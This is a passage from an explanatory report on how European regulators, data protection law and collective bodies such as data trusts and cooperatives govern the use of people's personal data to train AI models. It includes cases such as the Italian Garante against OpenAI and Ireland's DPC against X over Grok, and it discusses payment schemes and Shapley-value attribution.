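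| Order compliance | The company must rewrite its notice or remove usernames by a deadline |
| Limit or ban processing | The company must stop training, temporarily or for good |
| Order erasure | The company must delete posts it collected unlawfully |
| Impose a fine | For the most serious breaches, the company pays up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

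In March 2024, the EU Court of Justice held that a data protection authority may order the deletion of unlawfully processed data on its own initiative. This had been unclear because the GDPR links the power to order erasure to the individual right in Article 17. The case concerned a Budapest district that had collected residents' data to organise pandemic aid. If authorities had to wait for a request, a controller could keep unlawfully processed data for as long as the people concerned didn't know about it.

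An authority can therefore take the same action on a whole dataset that Marta can take only on items she has found. But which authority may act depends on where the company is based.

### Why most large developers answer to Dublin

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Microsoft, X and OpenAI because their main EU establishments are in Ireland. Authorities elsewhere can't overrule it on their own. But according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it must send them a draft of its decision, and if it rejects a reasoned objection from one of them, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) decides the dispute. In 2021 the EDPB used this procedure to make the DPC increase a fine on WhatsApp, and the final fine was €225 million.

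The system spares companies from dealing with some thirty regulators and should produce one consistent answer. It also means an authority can lose a case it has worked on for years, as Italy's did.

### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. By the end of April, about four weeks after the ban, ChatGPT was back in Italy, and the Garante had got OpenAI to introduce a form through which people across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, could object to the use of their data for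 training.

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users.

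The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Its reasoning, which became public in May, was about jurisdiction, although an early comment, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), said that the ruling had overturned the decision's substance. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the judge examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. In February 2024 the DPC had recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a pending case must move to the new lead authority if the company's main establishment changes before a final decision. The Garante had therefore lost its authority over the case more than eight months before it imposed the fine.

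The Garante had argued that the rule should not cover breaches that were already over when OpenAI set up in Dublin. The judge replied that a court would then have to examine the breaches just to determine who could investigate them. That is a sensible reason for a clear cut-off, but the rule also lets a company change its regulator in the middle of an investigation. The court made no finding about why OpenAI chose Dublin, and it did not decide whether the training was lawful, which is now a question for Ireland.

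Every EU data protection authority can still act against a company that has no establishment in the EU. OpenAI escaped a fine from the Garante, the Italian authority, by having an office in Dublin. In July 2026, however, the Garante fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 after investigating on its own initiative. Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026), an Italian news agency report, lists inadequate notices, a late impact assessment and weak protection for children among the failings. The company had also been late in appointing an EU representative, which the GDPR requires only of companies without an EU establishment.

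### Ireland and Grok

In May 2024, X began training its AI model Grok on EU users' public posts. In August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court to intervene. Kelly and O'Shea explain that the law it used lets it seek an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing. X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) describes the court application as the first such action by any lead authority. The court closed the case on 4 September after X made its undertaking permanent (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

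The case took less than a month and covered every EU user, including those who had never opened X's privacy settings. But the undertaking described in the DPC's announcement concerned only posts from one three-month period. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that X promised never to use EU users' data to train Grok. However, in April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether training Grok on public posts was lawful and transparent, which would make little sense if X had given up such training for good. The DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025 and does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

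In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports that X confirmed in November that it had stopped training on information about third parties collected by its agent, Grok Bot. The DPC had asked it to stop, but by then X had already used some of the material.

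### Can a regulator have a model deleted?

Pinsent Masons reports that X deleted the posts covered by its undertaking. Deleting them would not have changed any version of Grok already trained on them. In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that an authority that finds training unlawful may order the developer to delete the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. But the EDPB accepts that unlawful training need not prevent a model's later use if the developer has since made the model truly anonymous.

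Authorities have ordered companies to delete datasets. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs from the web to build a face-search tool for police forces. In October 2022 the CNIL fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in France. The following year the CNIL added €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof that it had obeyed. Any authority may act against a company with no EU establishment, but there may be no office or assets in the EU through which to enforce the order.

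A US case shows that deleting a model is feasible. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo app Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. Those were specialised models made by a small company. Deleting a general chatbot would affect millions of users and destroy a very expensive product, so retraining, unlearning or filters would usually be more proportionate. The threat of deletion is therefore most credible against a small model built largely from unlawfully collected data, such as one trained only on Marta's forum.

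### Changing a plan without a decision

Most of the influence that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has over AI training comes from talks with companies before they begin training. The DPC calls this a "voluntary, engagement-driven model", separate from its formal inquiries, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the DPC dealt with companies about some 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025.

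In LinkedIn's case, such talks led to changes that no member could have secured by objecting. In March 2025 the company told the DPC that it would start training its own generative models on EU members' data that November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and the number of years it would draw on. It also improved its notices, strengthened the measures that kept out data about under-18s, and added filters for pages and groups where people might share sensitive information, including trade union content.

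The Data Protection Commission (DPC) stresses that it has neither approved LinkedIn's training nor found it compliant, and it gives the same warning about Meta's. Without a finding, other authorities have no draft decision to challenge, although the DPC says it consults them. LinkedIn is also not subject to an order that it could break. The December 2026 commitments on private messages have the same weakness, and the DPC has not named the companies that made them, so users cannot check whether a particular service is covered.

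These talks are nevertheless quick and take place while changes are still easy to make. An inquiry that ends three years after training has begun may produce a clearer legal ruling but leave people worse protected in the meantime. The talks work best if companies believe a formal inquiry could follow and hurt them.

### The AI Act's training summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires model providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. The European Commission's template covers the dataset's approximate size, types of content and sources, including public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, large providers should describe their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content taken. The template also covers how providers respected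 copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The template has no field for how many people the data describes or how much of it is special-category data. The section on user data is more informative because providers state there whether they trained on people's interactions with their models and other services. AIAL found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, which suggests that companies were not following even the template's existing instructions. Marta might gain little if they did, because a small forum would probably not be among the largest 10 per cent of domains.

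The duty gives Marta no right of her own. A summary describes a dataset as a whole, and Article 53 does not let her ask whether her data is in it or have anything removed. The Commission can fine a provider for a poor summary. The AI Act expressly lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider, but it has no matching provision for people whose data went into the model. Under Recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights under other laws. Marta can use it to decide where to send a GDPR access request, and a regulator could use it to choose whom to investigate.

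### Where public enforcement fails

The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million for the year. It received 16,160 new cases, 45 per cent more than in 2024. Many people used AI to prepare their complaints, which added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork. The DPC must answer these complaints and also examine the training plans of some of the world's richest companies.

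Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, but in 2025 a single penalty against TikTok, for transferring users' data to China, made up €530 million of the €530.8 million total. According to the law firm William Fry, the DPC issued reprimands in its other decisions that year that found an infringement, and only some of them came with a fine. noyb says that companies have paid just 0.6 per cent of the DPC's fines and accuses the regulator of not enforcing the GDPR against large American companies. That figure shows how long companies can put off paying better than it measures the DPC's own effort, since the DPC can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and companies appeal against the large ones.

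Appeals can delay orders as well as fines. In April 2025 the DPC gave TikTok six months to bring its data transfers into compliance or suspend them. TikTok told the High Court that obeying would cost billions of dollars and force it to relocate thousands of staff, and in November the court paused the orders until it could hear the appeal. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). A developer ordered to delete a model would have a stronger argument for a delay, because it could not undo the deletion if it later won. By the time the appeal ended, the developer might have replaced the model anyway.

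Having one lead authority makes each of these problems worse, because too few staff or too much caution in Dublin affects people in every member state. The EDPB can correct a draft decision, but it has much less control over an inquiry that produces no draft. In exceptional circumstances, other authorities can take provisional measures on their own territory for up to three months. More resources would solve only part of the problem. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, a result that PPC Land attributes partly to a procedure that requires paper originals and duplicates.

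Even a fast and well-funded regulator would decide for people without having to ask them. LinkedIn and the DPC, for example, did not need members' agreement when they settled how many years of posts the company would use. Article 35(9) comes closest to giving people a say. It requires controllers to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives on planned processing "where appropriate", subject to commercial interests and security. A platform could consult a user association before training, but it could also decide that consultation was inappropriate, or consult and change nothing.

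## Deciding and bargaining as a group

Suppose the 10,000 members of Marta's forum want to decide together whether anyone may train on their posts, and on what terms. They need an organisation that can find out what members want and negotiate with developers for them. A data intermediary, which manages data or data rights for many people, could do this. Janssen and Singh (2022) list bargaining power as one of several reasons for having intermediaries, which might also help people manage their consent, earn money from their data or pool it for research.

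### Trusts, cooperatives and unions

The main forms of intermediary differ in how much each member hands over. Members of a data trust authorise trustees to exercise their data rights for them. Members of a data cooperative run the organisation, which negotiates for them, but each member still decides whether to consent. Members of a data union usually hand over the data itself, and the union sells it and shares the revenue. *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026), a UK government consultation paper, gives the example of Swash, which collects data from its members as they browse the web.

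| | Data trust | Data cooperative | Data union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | People who accept the trust's terms | Individuals, sole traders and small firms | People who contribute data |
| What they hand over | Authority to use their rights | Authority to negotiate | The data |
| Who decides | Trustees, within the terms | Members, who set a common position and then consent individually | Usually the operator, under its contract with members |
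| Duty owed to members | Undivided loyalty, which a court can enforce | To act in their best interest, under EU law | Mainly what the contract promises, plus any duties under EU law |

People use these labels loosely, so an intermediary's terms are a better guide to how it works than its name. The UK government describes cooperatives as working for shared aims and not for money, but one of its examples rewards members for their shopping data. The government also classes Worker Info Exchange, which requests data from companies on behalf of gig workers, as a data trust.

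### How a data trust would work

*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) borrows the trust from English law, in which a trustee holds a right and must use it for somebody else's benefit. The founders of a trust for the forum would first write its terms, which might allow training for medical research but not for advertising. Members who agreed with the terms would join and pool their rights of access, portability and erasure. Their posts could stay where they were, because the trustees need authority over the data but not a copy of it.

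The trustees would then negotiate with developers. They would make the members' data available to a developer that accepted the terms, and demand erasure if the developer later broke them. A member who disliked the results could switch to another trust. Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different aims, so that someone who cares mainly about research does not have to share one with someone who wants the highest price.

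Trustees owe their members undivided loyalty, a stricter duty than taking reasonable care. They may receive a fee, but they may not otherwise profit from the trust. If a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence reject proposals to make technology companies the trustees of their own users' data, because a company can't give undivided loyalty to its users while maximising returns for its shareholders.

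Some lawyers object that data can't be held in trust because it isn't property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust can hold almost any right. The trustee of a bank account, for example, holds a right to demand payment from the bank, not the cash itself. This is a good answer in English law, but most EU countries have no English-style trust law. Many do have legal roles that serve a similar purpose.

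A more serious problem is that the pooled rights are weak. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that a trust has power only if it can withdraw data as well as supply it. But when a developer relies on legitimate interests, members cannot use portability, and each of them needs personal reasons to object. The trustees of a trust with 10,000 members might therefore have to collect 10,000 sets of reasons, unless the developer offered an unconditional opt-out. They would also have to act before training began, because, as Lawrence explained in *A Conversation about the Delegability of Data Rights* (Gilman, Prewitt and colleagues, 2021), once somebody has gained an insight from pooled data, it doesn't matter if everyone then leaves.

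### Can Marta let someone else use her rights?

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit complain and sue on Marta's behalf, but the GDPR has no express rule on whether anyone can make an access request or an objection for her. In 2019 Delacroix and Lawrence thought that delegating the rights of access, portability and erasure would require new legislation. *Intermediating data rights exercises* (2022), which Delacroix co-wrote with Giannopoulou, Ausloos and others, argues that ordinary civil law already lets people appoint somebody to exercise these rights. It also calls for safeguards, because an intermediary can take advantage of its members just as a company can.

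EU lawmakers changed their position while writing the Data Governance Act, a 2022 law on data sharing. A recital in the draft ruled out delegating GDPR rights to a data cooperative. Delacroix reported in the 2021 discussion that an adviser to the European Commission had said even the drafters thought this wording was too broad. A European Parliament committee still wanted people to exercise their rights "in their own name". In recital 31 of the final Act, lawmakers wrote only that GDPR rights are personal and that data subjects "cannot waive such rights".

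Waiving a right means giving it up, while delegating it means letting someone else use it. A client who delegates a negotiation to a lawyer, for example, can still dismiss the lawyer. The change of wording suggests that Marta can delegate her rights as long as she can take them back. The Act supports this reading, since it covers services that help people exercise their GDPR rights. But a recital is not binding in the way an article is, and the EU Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the question.

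The GDPR does not expressly let people delegate their requests to an intermediary, and companies can use that doubt to refuse them. The UK's version has the same gap, and the UK government found that companies cite it when they reject requests from intermediaries. It has proposed allowing delegation expressly. California already lets consumers appoint an agent to make requests, and a business may ask for proof that the consumer agreed.

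### The Data Governance Act

The Act regulates data cooperatives and services that connect data holders or individuals with companies that want data. These intermediaries must notify a national authority before they start work but do not have to wait for approval, and one notification covers the whole EU. They may use an official label and logo if the authority confirms that they follow the rules.

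Intermediaries have to be neutral. They may not use members' data for their own purposes, so a technology company could not set up a cooperative for the forum and then train its own model on the posts. They must run the service through a separate legal entity, and they can't make their prices depend on whether a customer buys their other products. An intermediary that serves individuals must also act in their best interest, explain the intended uses before they consent, and give them a way to withdraw.

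The European Union's lawmakers also expected some intermediaries to trade data. In recital 28 they mention data pools that people set up jointly and license to others, rewarding everyone who contributes. This counts against the claim that European law has no mechanisms for market exchange, at least if the claim covers more than the GDPR. But the Act excludes services that focus on copyright-protected content. That could be a problem for the forum, because a long post may contain personal data and also be protected by copyright.

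The Act gives members a legal form for their organisation, but it does not require a developer to negotiate with an intermediary. It creates no new legal ground for using personal data, and data protection law prevails if the two conflict. A developer that can rely on legitimate interests may therefore scrape the forum without answering the cooperative's letters.

A separate part of the Act covers data altruism, meaning the donation of data for purposes such as healthcare, transport planning or research. Registered altruism organisations must be non-profit, and donors may be reimbursed only for their costs. Lawmakers hoped donations would create data pools large enough for machine learning. Patients could use such an organisation to decide who trains AI on their scans, and could withdraw their consent later, but they couldn't use it to negotiate a price.

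Uptake has been slow. Tech Policy Press' *Regulating data intermediaries*, written when enforcement had barely begun, called the list of registered intermediaries "modest to date". The list also includes services that only connect businesses, so even a long one would be weak evidence that individuals were bargaining over AI training.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed making registration voluntary for data intermediaries and dropping the requirement for a separate legal entity. Data altruism organisations would no longer have to follow a common rulebook. According to the UK government's summary, supporters expect lower costs and more new entrants. More intermediaries might well appear, but developers could ignore them as easily as before. Without a separate entity, it would also be harder to tell whether an intermediary was favouring its owner's other businesses.

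### What employees can agree with an employer

Article 88 of the GDPR already lets member states allow employers and employees' representatives to make binding, more specific rules about employees' data through collective agreements. A call centre's works council, which represents its staff, could agree with management that nobody may train a model on recorded calls, or that software must disguise the voices first. In Germany, such an agreement generally applies to the whole workforce, including employees who would have preferred different terms.

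The EU Court of Justice set limits on these agreements in December 2024. A German company had tested Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, with real employee data. Its works council had agreed to let it transfer certain details, such as names and work telephone numbers. One employee complained that the company had also transferred private contact details, salary information and his social security number. The court held that a collective agreement must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including those on legal grounds and special-category data. It also held that judges can fully review whether the processing is necessary, even if both sides have agreed that it is. Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 in 2025 for losing control of his data.

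Employees' representatives can therefore add to the GDPR's protection but can't bargain it away. This protects employees who disagree with a deal, but it also restricts what representatives can offer. A works council can't accept unlawful training in return for a pay rise. Article 88 doesn't help the forum's members, who have no common employer. The call centre's agreement would not bind an outside developer that scraped the same employees' posts.

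### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola acted together by coordinating individual access requests, without any special collective procedure. Worker Info Exchange and a drivers' union helped them. The drivers wanted to know how software allocated work, calculated pay and flagged suspected fraud, partly to bargain over their working conditions. Many of them worked in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam, where the companies had their European bases.

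Uber argued that this was an abuse of the right of access. An Amsterdam court rejected the argument in March 2021, holding that drivers may have other interests in their data besides checking how a company uses it. In April 2023 the appeal court went further and ordered both companies to disclose more about their automated decisions. It also found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers had been little more than symbolic. That October, a court held Uber liable for €584,000 in penalties because it had not fully complied.

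A campaign like this doesn't need a majority or a representative with lasting authority. Jef Ausloos, a Dutch-based legal researcher, made a similar point in the 2021 discussion about people who combined their records from a German credit agency to look for discrimination. He said having the data for "one second" was enough. Pooling access requests works well for exposing a company's practices, but it gives the group nothing to withhold. The drivers won information they could use in negotiations, but the courts did not order the companies to negotiate.

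The strategy may also become harder to use, because a broad reading of the Digital Omnibus's wording on abusive requests could revive Uber's argument.

### Why A and B need each other

Suppose a developer wants data from three people, A, B and C. A and B hold interchangeable data, so having data from either one is worth 10 to the developer, and having both adds nothing. C's data is different and adds 5, which brings the total to 15. Each group's bargaining power depends on how much the developer would lose if that group refused.

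| Who refuses | Value the developer still has | Loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 15 | 0 |
| B alone | 15 | 0 |
| C alone | 10 | 5 |
| A and C | 10 | 5 |
| A and B | 5 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 15 |

A's data is worth twice as much as C's, but A has no bargaining power alone because the developer can use B's instead. Together, A and B can withhold data worth 10. C can withhold data worth 5 alone, and adds no more than that by joining a group. The people who gain most from organising are therefore those whose data is interchangeable, such as thousands of strangers who have all written about their parents' divorces.

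Such groups are fragile. If A and B ask for 8 together and plan to take 4 each, the developer can offer B 5 for a separate deal. B gains 1, the developer saves 3, and A gets nothing. A could respond by asking for less than 5, and the price could fall until it barely compensated either of them for sharing their data. If a hundred people were in A's position, the developer would need only one of them to accept a separate deal.

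Matt Prewitt, a former competition lawyer who co-founded the RadicalxChange Foundation, compares this to crossing a picket line. In the 2021 discussion, he argued that groups need authority to bind their members, because companies will otherwise play people off against each other. He said this authority should be temporary, because a representative who holds it irrevocably can exploit the members.

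Even a one-year commitment is difficult under the GDPR, because members can withdraw consent at any time. But that right protects their ability to refuse, and a cooperative that bargains by withholding data needs to stop members from agreeing to separate deals. It might therefore be able to enforce a promise not to license the same data separately, without asking members to give up their right to withdraw. A court would have to decide whether such a promise was fair, especially if breaking it led to a large penalty.

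### Proposals to strengthen the group

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that people in A and B's position should organise by industry. They start from a familiar problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero even if producing it was expensive. They argue that AI makes this worse by making it easier to extract value from public information, and that the profits will go to whoever has the most capital.

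Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and online communities form joint ventures to license information together. These bodies could negotiate over permitted uses and reporting as well as payment. Members would also have to stop developers from obtaining the same material without a deal. Vincent and colleagues make an economic argument for this plan but do not test it. The plan also suits professional producers better than people like Marta, who wrote about her family for other members of a forum.

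RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* focuses more on getting into C's position by creating valuable datasets that developers can't find elsewhere. A trusted intermediary would control each dataset, and every individual could opt out. In one pilot, RadicalxChange and its partners designed a legal structure for a collection of UK choir recordings. Another pilot would give news organisations a tool for managing developers' access to their data. This approach is promising for choirs because they can make new recordings and keep them off the open web. It offers little to someone whose only relevant data is an old public post. Neither pilot is yet evidence that a large developer will accept a group's terms.

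In August 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, published a much more ambitious plan, *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026). It proposes US legislation that would require companies to bargain with certified "Data Rights Associations". An association could qualify with 25,000 members whose data a company uses, or with members who together generate an estimated $1 million of the company's annual revenue. It would owe its members duties of care, loyalty and disclosure. A forum of 10,000 people would usually be too small to qualify alone, but it could join a coalition.

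Once an association qualified, the company would have to negotiate with it in good faith and supply relevant information. If the two sides could not agree, each would submit a final offer and an arbitration panel would choose one. This should discourage extreme demands, since a side that asked for too much would risk losing to a more reasonable offer. The company would also need the association's permission before using members' data in AI models.

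Together, these rules would supply much of the bargaining power that individuals lack. Arbitrators could award something to A even though the developer could drop A without any loss. But they would need to estimate what A's contribution was worth, and the proposal has no formula for that. European lawmakers would also have to adapt the plan. For example, it allows notice periods for leaving an association, which would conflict with the GDPR if they delayed the withdrawal of consent.

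Prewitt co-wrote both this plan and the 2025 paper, and he co-founded RadicalxChange. The three proposals come from overlapping groups of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

### Is the group a cartel?

Two shops that agree on a minimum price normally break competition law, and A and B do something similar when they demand 8 together. Vincent and colleagues suggest that competition law may be the most basic obstacle to their plan, because producers who fear prosecution won't organise. They want competition authorities to create a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which joint bargaining would clearly be legal. They also concede that collective action by workers could go too far and create a "labor cartel".

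The Data Governance Act leaves competition law in place. The EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements applies to "undertakings", which broadly means anyone who engages in economic activity. Marta probably wasn't an undertaking when she wrote about the bakery, but a freelance journalist who licenses articles probably is. In 1999 the EU Court of Justice exempted collective agreements between employers and workers on pay and conditions from the ban, and in 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that protect some self-employed people who bargain over their working conditions. Neither clearly covers a group that sells access to data. The legal risk is therefore greatest for professional producers, who are also the most likely to organise.

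The public also has an interest in limiting collective bargaining. If a news cartel charged every developer the same high fee, Google could pay it more easily than a start-up could, so a measure meant to spread power might help the largest companies instead.

### Substitutes and old copies

A strike hurts an employer because past work can't replace the labour being withheld. Withholding data can hurt a developer less, because the developer can keep using an old copy. Suppose it already holds last year's version of A's data, which is still worth 8. If A and B now refuse to supply anything new, the developer loses 2 instead of 10. It may also replace the missing data by finding a similar forum, buying a licence from a publisher or generating synthetic text.

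Groups have more power over data that a developer needs continuously, such as news, current medical records or feedback from daily users of its products. Bargaining over an archive of old posts can work only if the law lets members stop the developer from continuing to use copies it already has. The American plan would partly do this by requiring permission to use members' data, but it would be hard to apply to models that companies have already trained.

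### Who would join?

In 2009 Facebook began something close to an experiment in collective decision-making by letting users vote on changes to its data policies. Few users voted, and the company ended the votes in 2012. Cochrane and colleagues argue that users had too little information and could only accept or reject options that Facebook had chosen. This criticism is fair, but users of a data trust would also face complicated choices, and many would have other demands on their time.

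Delacroix and Lawrence warn that only people who already understand data issues may join a trust. They suggest that governments might assign everyone else to a publicly funded default trust, much as some countries enrol workers in a pension scheme. People could leave or switch at any time. This would solve the problem of low membership, but the trustees would speak for millions of people who had never chosen them.

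The American proposal would extend some benefits to non-members instead. If an association won a ban on selling chatbot conversations to data brokers, the company would have to apply it by default to all similar users. The ban would protect Marta even if she had never heard of the association. She would then have less reason to join or pay a fee, so the plan reserves other benefits, such as payments, for members.

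### When members disagree

Marta may want no training at all, while Jonas would accept it for a fee. They could join separate trusts, which can work if each person's data concerns only that person. But Jonas's hospital photo shows Marta, so his trust could license a picture that she wants to keep out of training. She could still object or demand erasure herself under the GDPR, but only if she knew about the licence.

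Cochrane and colleagues would let one association sue another for granting permissions that unreasonably harmed the first association's members. They expect this to encourage associations to agree on terms before dealing with a company. The right to sue might instead give a cautious association something close to a veto, because even a weak claim could take years to resolve.

The Data Governance Act largely leaves groups to resolve disagreements over data that relates to several members. Recital 31 says that cooperatives could "potentially" find solutions. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest family trusts for genetic data, in which a person could place her data for the benefit of her children. But her brother's DNA would reveal much of the same information, and he might have joined a different trust.

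## Paying people for their data

In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins agreed to let Microsoft train AI on some of its non-fiction books for $5,000 a title, which it splits equally with the author. So a market in training data exists, and some individuals earn money from it. But buyers mostly pay for works, and hardly ever pay the people the data describes.

### Who gets the money

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who report the HarperCollins deal, compiled a list of 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025 using company announcements, filings and press reports. Most transactions stay private, so it is hard to know how typical the listed deals are. They distinguish five pricing types.

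| Pricing type | What the buyer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, song, picture or minute of video | Freepik licensed about 200 million stock images at 2 to 4 cents each |
| Aggregate licence | Access to a whole collection for a set time | OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years |
| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking data | Scale AI pays crowd workers to annotate data |
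| Commission | New data made to order | Mercor hires experts to write training material |
| Open commons | Nothing | Anyone can download Common Crawl |

Their main finding is that only 7 of the 24 deals pay the original creator, while the other 17 pay only intermediaries such as publishers and platforms. However, their own list marks eight deals as paying creators, nine as not paying them, and seven as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. The extra deal may be Anthropic's settlement with authors, which ended a lawsuit and was not a licence. The list also includes Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica, which is hardly a payment for training data. The figure of 7 in 24 is therefore a rough guide, though the nine deals marked as not paying creators include some of the largest licences.

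All eight deals that pay creators pay them for something they produced, such as books, journalism, music, video or expert answers, and none pays people for data about them. Tempus, an American health-data company, has a three-year, $200 million deal for anonymised patient and genetic data, and the list records no payment to the patients. If Jonas took the photo of Marta in hospital, he probably owns the copyright, so a developer licensing the photo would pay him and would not have to pay her.

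### What a Reddit user's share would be

Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. When Reddit prepared to list on the stock market in early 2024, it reported about 73 million daily users and 268 million weekly users. If Reddit divided all of Google's money equally, the payment would be 82 cents a year for each daily user, or 22 cents if it were shared among weekly users.

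Reddit can license the same posts to other developers, because the deal is not exclusive. Ten such deals, split equally, would bring each daily user about $8 a year. An equal split would be unfair to the people who write most of the useful posts, and would leave out those who wrote for years and then closed their accounts. Paying by contribution would be fairer but would cost more to administer.

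The sum is what one buyer paid a platform that already held the posts. The users who wrote them took no part in the negotiation, so the sum doesn't measure what they would have asked for.

### Why individuals rarely sell

If Marta lets a developer read her forum post before paying, the developer has a copy and no longer needs to buy it. Martens, a senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, points out that a seller can't display data in a showroom. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this problem the "verification paradox". A buyer who can't inspect data will offer only the value of average data, so people with better data have less reason to sell.

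A buyer who inspected a recording still couldn't tell whether the speaker had agreed to its sale. Under the GDPR, the buyer also risks the speaker withdrawing consent later.

Economists call data non-rival because any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Marta could sell her post to ten developers, but the first buyer could also sell copies to the other nine unless its contract forbade that and she could detect a breach.

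Her post also adds very little to a large model, so a developer would spend more on drafting her contract than it would gain from the text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that individual creators usually fall below the minimum deal size that AI companies will consider. Free collections keep prices low, and a developer that can lawfully scrape her post has no reason to pay for it.

### A formula for a fair share

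If a developer did set money aside for contributors, somebody would have to divide it. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It pays each contributor the average of what they add to every possible group of the others. For contributor i among n people, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a group that does not include i, |S| is the number of people in it, and v(S) is the value of their data. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the people in S join before i if everyone joins in random order. The second bracket is the value that i's data then adds.

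In the earlier example, A and B hold interchangeable data worth 10 to a developer, and C's different data adds 5. The formula can divide this value among them. The calculation for A has four cases.

| Who has already joined | What A adds | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| B | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 1/6 | 1.67 |
| B and C | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

A's share is the total, 5. B also gets 5 because B's position is identical to A's, and C gets 5 because C adds 5 in any order. The shares add up to 15. A would probably get less in a market, having no bargaining power alone. The arbitrators in the American plan for data associations could use the Shapley value as a starting point.

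The result depends on who counts as a contributor, which the formula does not determine. The data produces nothing until a developer trains on it, so the developer could claim a share too. If the developer is a fourth participant, it receives 9.17, C receives 2.50, and A and B receive 1.67 each.

It also rewards duplication. If A opens a second account and reposts the same material, there are three interchangeable suppliers, and each account earns 3.33. A then collects 6.67 without contributing anything new.

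Computation is a bigger obstacle. An exact answer requires the value of every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each extra person. Twenty contributors form more than a million groups, and a developer would have to train and test a model for nearly all of them. Researchers use samples and shortcuts instead. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, cite a proposal to pay creators by Shapley values but consider attributing a model's output to its sources "still largely unsolved". Outsiders can't attempt this attribution for most commercial models, because the companies don't disclose the training data. Wührl and colleagues add that some creators want credit more than money, and that a flat licence fee, which doesn't require tracing each output, might satisfy those who only want to be paid.

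### The economic case for consumer ownership

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti made an influential case for letting consumers own their data. They start from the waste that occurs when only one company uses data that many could use. Records from one carmaker's vehicles, for example, could improve every carmaker's software at once.

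In one economic model, companies improve their products with data that consumers generate by buying things. If companies own this data, each keeps much of it to itself, because a rival that obtained it might drive the company out of business. Companies also give too little weight to their customers' privacy. If consumers own the data, they sell it to many companies because they don't care whether one displaces another, but they hold some back to protect their privacy. In the model's numerical example, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome. Company ownership does worse, and a ban on sharing data between companies does much worse.

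That outcome requires consumers to know how much privacy they will lose with each sale and to be able to trade cheaply through an intermediary that makes no excess profit. The model also leaves out data externalities, which can push the price of Marta's data too low.

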